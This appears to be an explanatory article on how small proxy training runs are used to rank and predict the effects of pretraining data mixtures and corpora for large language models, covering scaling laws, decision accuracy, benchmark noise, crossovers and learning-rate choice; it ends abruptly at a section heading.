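# Predicting the effects of pretraining data mixtures from small proxy experiments

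## Data mixtures, small proxy runs and what they are meant to predict

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a large language model. Developers assemble a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and train the model to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence this one simple process produces.

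Developers usually sort candidate pretraining text into domains, which are groups of documents that they treat as one unit. A domain may be as broad as a source (web pages, code repositories) or as narrow as one topic of web text. The mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a list of nonnegative weights p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, one for each of m domains, that sum to one. A run on R tokens then takes pᵢ × R tokens from domain i.

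In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected about 9 trillion tokens and built a 5.9-trillion-token training set from them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the shares in that set: 76.9% general web text, 12.6% academic PDFs (about 740 billion tokens), 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics. Other open projects use different shares. SmolLM3's mixture is 12% code, while Marin's is 6.1% code and 92.6% web text.

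Besides setting the mixture, developers choose which sources to collect, which documents to throw out and how to remove duplicates. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a complete set of these choices a data recipe.

Developers usually can't choose a recipe by training the full model on each candidate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, note that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on pretraining and the two shorter stages that follow it. Trying 25 recipes one after another on that cluster would take more than three years, and would cover very few of the possible mixtures. With 24 domains and weights that move in steps of ten percentage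 points, there are over 92 million.

Developers train small proxy models and use them to choose the data for a much larger model of similar design, called the target model. The Olmo 3 team worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Loss, compute and the standard scaling law

Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. The model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token, and the loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

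Loss per token depends on how the developer split the text into tokens. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. If a model gives the five-byte answer "Paris" a probability of 1 in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits, or 2 bits per byte. Lower values are better. Ettinger and colleagues compute bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmark questions, so that it tracks task performance and not just fluency in web text.

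Researchers comparing recipes have to score every model on the same text, whichever unit they use. The choice of text still affects the comparison, because a model trained mostly on code will score well on code. No neutral test set exists for deciding which data is best in general.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a run. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. About two operations per parameter and token go on making the prediction and four on working out how to correct it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which saw 5.5 trillion tokens in its main stage, the formula gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs. A proxy model with 30 million parameters, at 100 tokens per parameter, needs about 5 × 10¹⁷. Around two million such runs would fit into the large one's budget.

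What connects the two scales is a scaling law, a formula for loss as a function of size and data. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs. It often goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable.
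- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

The constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. The last two terms shrink slowly; if α were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would remove about a fifth of the second term. Hoffmann and colleagues used the law to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data, and concluded that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion. The law is less good at forecasting the loss of a much larger run, which is the use that matters here. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's errors grow as the compute gap widens between the fitted runs and the predicted ones.

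A more basic limitation is that the formula does not include the mixture. Its five constants describe one mixture, and all of them may change with a different one. Mixing laws are formulas that take the mixture as an input, and they are meant to fill this gap.

### Which recipe, how good, and whether at all

"Predicting the effect of the data" can mean at least three things, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

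A developer may only want to know which of two recipes will do better at target scale. Magnusson and colleagues score these forecasts by decision accuracy, the share of all recipe pairs for which the small runs pick the recipe that does better in the large model. Their 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about 150 right.

The developer may instead want to predict the actual loss or benchmark score. Prediction error, the gap between forecast and outcome, measures how accurate such a forecast is. Suppose two recipes will score 61 and 60 at target scale. A forecast of 55 and 54 is off by six points but still leads to the right choice, while a forecast of 60.2 and 60.6 is off by less than one point and leads to the wrong one. A small prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision when the candidates are close, as they often are. Magnusson and colleagues found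 that changing only the random seed (which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data) could produce a standard deviation of up to two points of accuracy among 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same recipe.

Choosing the winner from one small scale rests on an assumption, rank invariance: the order of the recipes on small models is the same as on large ones. In Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, it appears as the implicit premise of methods that optimize a mixture on a proxy model and transfer it directly. Nothing in the form of the scaling law guarantees it. Take two invented recipes, with x for compute as a multiple of the proxy run's:

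- Recipe P has loss 2.00 + 1.00/x^0.15.
- Recipe Q has loss 1.90 + 1.15/x^0.15.

At proxy scale, P is ahead, 3.00 to 3.05. The curves meet at about 15 times that compute, and at 1,000 times Q is ahead, 2.31 to 2.35. A scale at which the order flips is called a crossover. Even a careful ranking of P and Q at x = 1 would not reveal it, but runs at several sizes might.

Rank invariance is a matter of degree, and one common way to measure it is the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. When Chen, Murray and colleagues compared proxy models with 1-billion-parameter targets trained on the same mixtures, the correlation was above 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million.

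The last kind of forecast is whether the large model will have a particular ability at all. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. If every proxy model gets 25% on a test with four options, the scores can't be used to rank the mixtures, and a curve fitted to them stays flat even if larger models improve.

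The target model may later pass a capability threshold, which is a value of model size, or of a data variable such as the share of one domain, past which a measured ability rises from near the floor over a narrow range. Some apparent thresholds are partly a product of the scoring. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so it can jump even when the probability of the right answer has been rising gradually, and a continuous measure such as bits per byte may show that gradual rise. This is encouraging for prediction, but a developer still has to know at what probability the model starts getting answers right.

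An accurate forecast of loss does not show which capabilities a model will have. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His claim, made on social media, is far too sweeping to serve as evidence, but he is right to distinguish predicting loss from predicting capabilities.

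### Reweighting, filtering and repeating

"Changing the data" can mean several things. Reweighting changes each domain's share of the mixture but not the documents in it. For example, the 25 recipes of Magnusson and colleagues include blends of two existing corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in which DCLM-Baseline makes up 25%, 50% or 75%. In filtering, a rule or a trained classifier scores each document, and the developer keeps, say, the top tenth. This changes the contents of a domain, so "web text" may behave like a different domain after a strict filter. The developer can also add new documents, as the Olmo 3 team did with its academic PDFs, or train on existing ones more than once.

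In practice these changes are hard to separate because good data is scarce. If a domain has 60 billion tokens and the target run uses 6 trillion, the model trains on the whole domain once at a weight of 1% and ten times at 10%. Sedova, Seto and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, describe the trade-off: with too little of the scarce data, the model gets little exposure to the domain, and with too much, it repeats the same examples with diminishing returns and eventually overfits, memorizing them at the expense of performance on new text.

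A proxy run can easily test a reweighting without the repetition that would come with it at full size. At the same 10% weight, a small model trained on 3 billion tokens draws 300 million from the domain, half a percent of what is available, so it doesn't need to repeat any. A strict filter causes the same problem because it shrinks the supply of data.

### How much depends on the data

In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the recent progress in pretraining came from data and how much from the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and one public corpus (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained combinations of these recipes and corpora at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, varying the model's size at each budget to find the best split between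 parameters and tokens. Because the corpora differed, they could not compare the models by loss, so they scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

They expressed progress as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times more compute the 2019 version needs to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the multiplier was 12.0 for the newer data and 3.7 for the newer model recipes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already raised the possibility that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, and the experiment supports that, at least at this scale.

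If the two factors simply multiplied, moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair would reduce compute by a factor of about 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57 per year compounds to only about 15 over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variance in scores across the grid. But effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. The grid also had only one run per cell, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

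The factor of 12 also combines the effects of every kind of data change, including better text extraction, stricter filtering and larger crawls. Reweighting alone has a smaller but considerable effect. In tests on 1-billion-parameter models, Chen, Murray and colleagues found a mixture that needed about a third of the training steps to match a run that sampled each domain in proportion to its size.

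The main limit of Patel and Han's comparison is scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters, and the main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 100,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text, and that several of the model improvements help only in large runs. They tuned the learning rate but few other settings. Their benchmarks consist of English prose questions, which may explain why the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText. The Pile is a 2020 corpus with 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and code, while OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han expect the much larger Pile to overtake OpenWebText eventually, which would mean that the ranking reverses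 at a compute budget larger than any they tested.

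## Ranking candidate corpora at one small scale

The simplest way to choose between corpora is to train a small model on each, then train the large model on the corpus whose small model scores best on a shared set of benchmarks. The small models all have the same architecture, size, number of training tokens and training settings. It's hard to check whether this method picks the best corpus for the large model, because that requires training large models on the rejected corpora too.

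Magnusson and colleagues trained modestly sized models on all their candidate corpora, including the ones that performed poorly. Their suite contains 1,050 models (25 recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds) and took about 820,000 H100 hours. The recipes include well-known web corpora, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and many variants. For instance, the suite includes the full Dolma 1.7 corpus and versions without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit posts, and without the Flan instruction examples. Other recipes apply the same quality filter at different strictness. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found best for a fixed compute budget. Developers often exceed the Hoffmann ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

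The target models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Each recipe's score is the average accuracy on the ten multiple-choice tasks of OLMES over three complete runs.

If there are no ties, Kendall's τ (a standard rank correlation) equals twice the decision accuracy minus one, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

In experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs of recipes correctly. One such run uses about 2% of the target model's compute, so trying all 25 recipes takes about half the compute of one target run. The share of pairs ordered correctly rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. A partly trained larger model ranked the recipes as well as a finished smaller one that had used the same compute.

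### Sixty wrong calls out of 300

With 300 pairs, 80% decision accuracy means that 240 are ranked correctly and 60 incorrectly. The metric weights an error between recipes half a point apart the same as one between recipes ten points apart, although the second loses far more performance. Noise reverses small gaps more easily than large ones, and a suite with five versions of Dolma 1.7 probably has many small gaps.

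As a rough illustration, suppose the 25 recipes have a true ranking, and the small runs correctly order every pair more than five places apart but order the other pairs at random. Of the 300 pairs, 110 are at most five places apart, so the small runs would misorder about 55, for a decision accuracy of about 82%. A ranking that scores 80% may therefore separate good recipes from mediocre ones quite well and still be nearly useless for choosing among the top half dozen. A developer who takes the small-scale winner would then get a good recipe, though probably not the best one.

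If the truly best recipe comes last in the small runs and the rest are in the correct order, only 24 pairs are wrong. Decision accuracy is then 92%, even though the developer discards the best recipe first.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) directly measures how much performance a team loses by choosing recipes from proxy results. The team trains large models on the k recipes that look best on the proxies and compares the result with the best recipe it could have chosen. The difference is called top-k regret. With standard learning rates on the proxies, this regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when k was small. Much lower learning rates reduced it, so some of the apparent limitation of small models comes from how developers train them.

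Small runs are safer for shortlisting corpora than for choosing the best one. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) suggest using models under 100 million parameters to discard the weak corpora, then 1-billion-parameter models to rank the rest. With N candidates and k survivors, the total compute is N·C₁ + k·C₂ + C_T, where C₁, C₂ and C_T are the compute for each small run, each 1-billion-parameter run and the target run. If there are 25 candidates and five survivors, and the two kinds of proxy run use 0.1% and 3% of the target's compute, the total is 117.5% of one target run, compared with 2,500% for training on every candidate at full size. Koh and colleagues tested the components of this scheme separately and left the combined version to future work.

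### Noise, spread and the choice of benchmark

Suppose two recipes truly differ by d points at the small scale, and each run's score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the better recipe scores higher is Φ(d/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 64% when d is half of σ, 76% when d equals σ, and 92% when d is twice σ. A benchmark is therefore useful for ranking when the gaps between recipes are large relative to the noise, whether because the gaps are large or because the noise is small.

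Magnusson and colleagues measured noise and spread on their 150-million-parameter models. Noise is the standard deviation across the three seeds, averaged over recipes, and spread is the standard deviation of the recipes' mean scores. Some predictable tasks, such as MMLU (a large set of exam questions from many subjects), had little noise, while others, such as ARC Easy (a set of school science questions), had a wide spread.

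The compute needed for a reliable ranking therefore varies widely between tasks. ARC Easy was consistently predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, became predictable only from partly trained copies of the target models, which defeats the purpose of using a small proxy. On HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), SocialIQA and WinoGrande, decision accuracy stayed flat over a range of compute budgets and rose only above a certain level. A developer whose proxies all fall below that level could use several times more compute without ranking the corpora any more accurately, and might wrongly conclude that the choice of data doesn't affect performance on the task.

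Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a test that a developer can run on a benchmark before relying on it. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), also divided by the mean. Using checkpoints takes less compute than repeating training runs. To test whether checkpoint noise can stand in for run-to-run noise, the team trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise tracked both kinds of run-to-run noise, with R² of 0.82 and 0.86.

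Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with decision accuracy on the OLMES tasks, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. That leaves over a third of the variation in accuracy unexplained, as one would expect if some wrong decisions come from real changes in the order of the corpora between scales rather than from noise.

The ratio can also guide improvements that need little extra compute. Heineman and colleagues averaged the last few checkpoints of both the small and large models, which raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when predicting from 60 million parameters to 1 billion. They also found that 16 MMLU subjects with high ratios ranked the recipes better than the whole test did, by 2.6 points. Adding questions can make a benchmark worse at ranking recipes if the extra ones are mostly noise. Many of the noisy subjects also had a high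 rate of wrong answer keys. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same analysis to the benchmarks for Olmo 3 and removed BoolQ because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

### The probability of the right answer

Accuracy can hide a gradual rise in the probability of the right answer, so Magnusson and colleagues tried ranking the small models by that probability, averaged over the questions and adjusted for answer length. They still ranked the target models by accuracy.

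For most small sizes, this measure worked at least as well as any other tried, and on five of the ten tasks raw answer probabilities were better than accuracy. Measures of this kind made MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code-writing tests, MBPP and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable at 0.01% of the target's compute, which is roughly the compute needed to train one model with 10 million parameters.

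Models this small can hardly write a working program, and ranking them by the share of programs that worked was no better than guessing. But the probabilities they assigned to correct programs differed between recipes, and those differences predicted which 1-billion-parameter models would write more working code.

The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, where decisions stayed close to chance. More than 80% of decisions were correct only when Magnusson and colleagues scored the target models by probability as well. The cause may be noise in the target models' accuracy rather than a lack of information about mathematical ability in the small models. At 1 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of accuracy at 1.2 for GSM8K and 1.9 for Minerva MATH. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the 25 recipes was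 barely larger than the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of one model, so the recipes' order was mostly noise, which no small-scale measurement could predict.

Heineman and colleagues also compared each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers, using 150-million-parameter models to predict the order at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
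|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Each column uses the same measure at both scales, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that the small runs predicted which large models would have lower bits per byte on the solutions, not which would solve more problems. The distinction may not matter much if bits per byte at 1 billion parameters is a good guide to problem solving at 30 billion, but neither experiment tests that.

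As the proxies approached the target's size, ranking corpora by accuracy tended to work better than ranking them by answer probability, and on some tasks the decisions based on probability got worse with more compute. At small scale, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text from the task's domain the model has seen. If so, the total would be a good first filter for corpora but a poor way to tell which of two strong models is better at rejecting wrong answers.

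Newer measures score the small model on a whole worked solution. Koh and colleagues compute the small model's loss on a reasoning trace written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. They reached 80.8% decision accuracy on the same 25 recipes with proxies under 100 million parameters, though on only two of the tasks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, need only the text of the solution. Their best measure is the share of its tokens that were among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. It passed 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while ranking by benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of that compute to do the same.

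That is a very large saving, but Patel and colleagues chose this measure from 80 after seeing how well each did on the 25 recipes. Different measures did best in their other experiments. A developer who has to choose a measure in advance for new corpora should expect somewhat less than 85%.

### Crossovers

More seeds and better measures reduce noise, but they can't prevent the mistakes that crossovers cause. Magnusson and colleagues report that the scaling trends in their suite cross often, but that true crossovers are hard to distinguish from evaluation noise. Since ranking at one small size is correct for 80% of pairs, crossovers can cause wrong calls on at most a fifth of them.

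The obvious remedy is to train each recipe at several sizes and extrapolate. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps. The first fits the loss on a task as a function of compute C, and the second converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

They fitted these curves for each recipe and ranked the recipes by predicted accuracy at the target size. This method can in principle predict a crossover, but none of the eight versions they tried ranked recipes more reliably than a single size did for the same compute. Even with every size below the target included, the better versions missed the target's accuracy by about three points on average, an error too large to separate recipes one or two points apart.

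Part of the reason is that extrapolation magnifies noise. Extending a straight line through the scores y₁ and y₂ at two sizes by an equally long step gives a forecast of 2y₂ − y₁. If each score has an independent error of σ, the forecast has an error of √5·σ, or about 2.2 times as much. Fitting a curve to more sizes averages out some of the noise, but the extra runs use compute that could have gone into one larger proxy. Extrapolation helps only when crossovers cause more mistakes than the added noise does.

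In this suite they apparently didn't, but going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, with tokens in proportion, increases compute only about 50-fold. The largest models in the small-scale data experiments of Ettinger and colleagues had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and the main training stage of their 32-billion-parameter model used about 1,500 times as much compute. Curves have far more room to cross over that range, so the result doesn't show that one size is enough in general. For this reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes a more compute-intensive approach, with 53 models per dataset spread over a thousandfold range of compute.

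*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published example of a corpus's rank changing with model size. It compares models of 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on each of nine corpora for 300 billion tokens. Conventional web corpora kept roughly the same order at every size. MixtureVitae, which contains a large share of mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction data, ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion, it almost matched FineWeb-Edu, averaging 0.56 across 11 tasks against FineWeb-Edu's 0.57. A developer who ranked the corpora at the smallest size and kept only the top half would have dropped MixtureVitae.

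MixtureVitae's rise seems to come largely from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tasks that reward instruction-like data and on which very small models usually score near chance. At the largest size, MixtureVitae scored 0.39 on MMLU and 0.49 on CommonsenseQA, while FineWeb-Edu scored 0.26 and 0.21, about what a model would get by guessing. FineWeb-Edu was still ahead on the other nine tasks, 0.64 to 0.59 on average. A small-scale average therefore underrates a corpus that mainly helps with abilities that appear late, because it includes the corpus's losses on easy tasks but not its later gains on hard ones.

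Crossovers can also occur over much smaller differences in model size when the recipes differ in how often they repeat scarce data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports one between 35 and 80 million parameters. The smaller model did better with 36 passes over a Wikipedia-derived dataset than with 24, while the larger model's loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24 passes than with 36. Some mixing laws allow for such changes by letting the best mixture depend on model size.

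### Targets above 1 billion parameters

The tests with larger target models are encouraging but cover far fewer corpora. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared ten ways of curating web text at 7 billion parameters. The final scores had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million parameters, 0.96 with those at 1 billion and 0.98 with those at 3 billion. These are correlations between scores, not ranks, so a few very good or very bad methods can raise them even if the smaller models put the leading candidates in the wrong order.

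*FLUX* (2026) reports that its new web corpus, also called FLUX, beat DCLM, which beat FineWeb, at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. FLUX led DCLM by 1.1 points on the nine-task average at both smaller sizes. The order was less stable on single benchmarks. On ARC Easy, FLUX was two points ahead at 530 million parameters and one and a half points behind at 1 billion. With gaps this small, the reversal could be a real crossover or noise, which is a reason to rank corpora by an average over many tasks.

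*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studied a narrower question, how large a model is needed to rewrite web text into training data. The effect of the rewriting model's size was consistent across trained models from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training, and found that the ranking of seven recipes carried over only roughly from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The top two swapped places, though they were only 0.02 points apart at 7 billion.

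Koh and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters to predict which of two corpora would be better at 7 billion, and they were right on all five benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one corpus won on four of the benchmarks, so always choosing it would have been right four times.

Loss seems to carry over from small models to large ones more reliably than benchmark scores do. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the losses of small and large models trained on the same datasets remained strongly correlated even when the large models used 370 times as much compute. The correlation was somewhat weaker on a few tasks, such as SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

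Nobody has repeated the 25-recipe experiment with larger targets, probably because it would take too much compute. Training 7-billion-parameter target models alone, with the same 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds, would take about twice the compute of the main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

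## Choosing training settings for the small runs

Magnusson and colleagues trained all their models of a given size with the same settings, so only the data recipe differed between runs. This comparison can mislead, because the team that trains the large model will tune its settings to the chosen recipe. A recipe that does poorly with shared settings may do best when each recipe has settings tuned to it.

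The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters. If it is too low, the model learns little from its token budget, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot. The best rate depends partly on the training text. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on six mixtures from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus with labels for how closely each document resembles Wikipedia. Mixtures with more Wikipedia-like text needed higher learning rates. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the mixture with 70% Wikipedia-like text looked best, but after the learning rate was tuned, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's.

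Wang and colleagues define the best recipe as the one with the lowest loss after tuning the training settings. If L(i, λ) is the target model's validation loss with recipe i and settings λ, the developer wants the i that minimizes min_λ L(i, λ). Comparing recipes at one fixed λ can give a different answer.

### A reversal between two similar learning rates

The ranking of two corpora can flip even when the model stays the same size. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with a variant they describe as more strictly deduplicated, which they made by tightening a filter that removes documents with a lot of internal repetition. The original filter drops a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The variant lowers that limit to 8% and lowers the limits for sequences of six to ten words by similar amounts.

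They trained 125-million-parameter models on both corpora at two similar learning rates, each close to the best one, with three seeds. At the lower rate, DCLM-Baseline had the lower validation loss and the higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the higher rate, the variant did better on both measures. They suggest that more repetitive text favors lower learning rates, which is plausible but only a guess.

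A single step of gradient descent shows how such a flip can happen. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so the step changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in validation loss:

Δℓ_val ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b, where a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and b = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ.

- a is the gradient alignment. It is large when a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the validation loss.
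- b is the curvature of the validation loss along the step, with H the matrix of its second derivatives. When b is large, the step soon overshoots.

Halving η halves the first term but quarters the second, so at very low learning rates only alignment affects the order of the datasets. At higher rates, curvature can reverse that order. In a made-up example, the first dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 10, and the second has a = 0.9 and b = 6. At η = 0.02, the first reduces the loss more, by 0.0180 against 0.0168. The reductions are equal at η = 0.05, and at η = 0.08 the second dataset reduces the loss more, by 0.0528 against 0.0480.

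### Tiny learning rates

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy models at learning rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, ten to a hundred times lower than usual, so that alignment determines the ranking. They also derive an upper limit for a safe rate, which is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two recipes, so nearly identical recipes need an even lower rate.

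The expansion alone doesn't justify using low learning rates to compare recipes. The largest reduction in loss from one step is a²/(2b), which is 0.050 for the first invented dataset and 0.0675 for the second. The second is therefore better when each dataset has its best learning rate, even though the first is better at every low rate. Experiments have to test whether low rates pick the recipe that is best after tuning.

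Wang and colleagues did more than 20,000 training runs on 23 recipes. Ten recipes are versions of the Pile, six are the RedPajama-V2 mixtures, and four are versions of DCLM-Baseline with stricter repetition filters. The other three are C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline itself. The proxies had 70 or 125 million parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT model families. The main targets had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. The team tuned the target for each recipe, trying six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

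At standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the proxies' ranking and the ranking from the tuned 774-million-parameter targets was below 0.75. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy families. At these low rates, 70-million-parameter proxies reached a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of their training steps, so a developer could stop them there and save most of the compute.

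A developer only uses the top of the ranking, so Wang and colleagues also report the top-k decision regret described earlier. If S_k is the set of k recipes that the proxies rank highest and L*(i) is the target's tuned loss on recipe i, then

regret(k) = min over i in S_k of L*(i) − min over all i of L*(i).

The regret is zero whenever the best recipe is among the k the team tries at full size. It was more than 0.25 at standard learning rates, and tiny rates reduced it. A regret of 0.25 corresponds to about 28% higher perplexity, which is similar to the difference between the best and worst of the six RedPajama-V2 mixtures after tuning.

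### What a barely trained model can measure

A model trained at such a low rate hardly changes. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. A 125-million-parameter proxy trains for about 19,000 steps, so at 10⁻⁶ a parameter can move by about 0.02 in total, compared with nearly 6 at the standard 3 × 10⁻⁴. At the low rate, the proxy's loss mostly reflects how closely the training data resemble the validation data, which is also how Wang and colleagues explain the method's success.

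In these experiments, resemblance to the validation text happened to be a good guide. The validation data came from the Pile, and so did ten of the 23 recipes. The ranking also improved on most of the five benchmarks, so the effect isn't confined to Pile text. But all five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in English, so a developer who wants a corpus for advanced mathematics or programming has less reason to trust the method. Two corpora may resemble the validation text equally closely even though only one contains something that a model learns late in training.

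Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for a much simpler kind of model, a random-feature model, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer learns. They show that if the model is wide enough, training with a small learning rate ranks two datasets by the best loss each allows. The proof also requires a learning rate of at least c₀/T, where T is the number of training steps and c₀ is a constant, so that the model has time to approach its best fit. The proxies trained at 10⁻⁶ probably stop far short of that. The theorem therefore supports using a small learning rate, but not necessarily in a short run.

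The experiments also stopped at 1 billion parameters, and every model saw each document only once. Larger target models may depend less on tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of several sizes on the same data with random settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If that trend continues, fixed settings distort the ranking mainly in the small proxy runs.

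This suggests another remedy, tuning every proxy. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 random settings per model size to fit an accurate scaling law, so tuning 25 recipes as thoroughly at one model size would take 6,400 runs. Based on their estimates of relative compute, those runs would together use about a tenth as much compute as one 1-billion-parameter run if the proxies have 4 million parameters, and about six times as much if they have 34 million. However, they do not recommend using their method to compare data, because two models with the same loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different data.

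Other results suggest that the problem is smaller than the DCLM reversal implies. *DataComp-LM* reports that its datasets kept their order across several combinations of learning rate and weight decay. *Predictable Scale* (2025) finds that model size and the number of training tokens are enough to predict the best learning rate, and that this holds for different kinds of data. These findings are compatible with the reversal, because a shared learning rate may be nearly optimal for every recipe and still reduce each one's performance by a slightly different amount. Such small differences can change the ranking of two recipes only if they perform similarly.

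### Comparison with the 80% result

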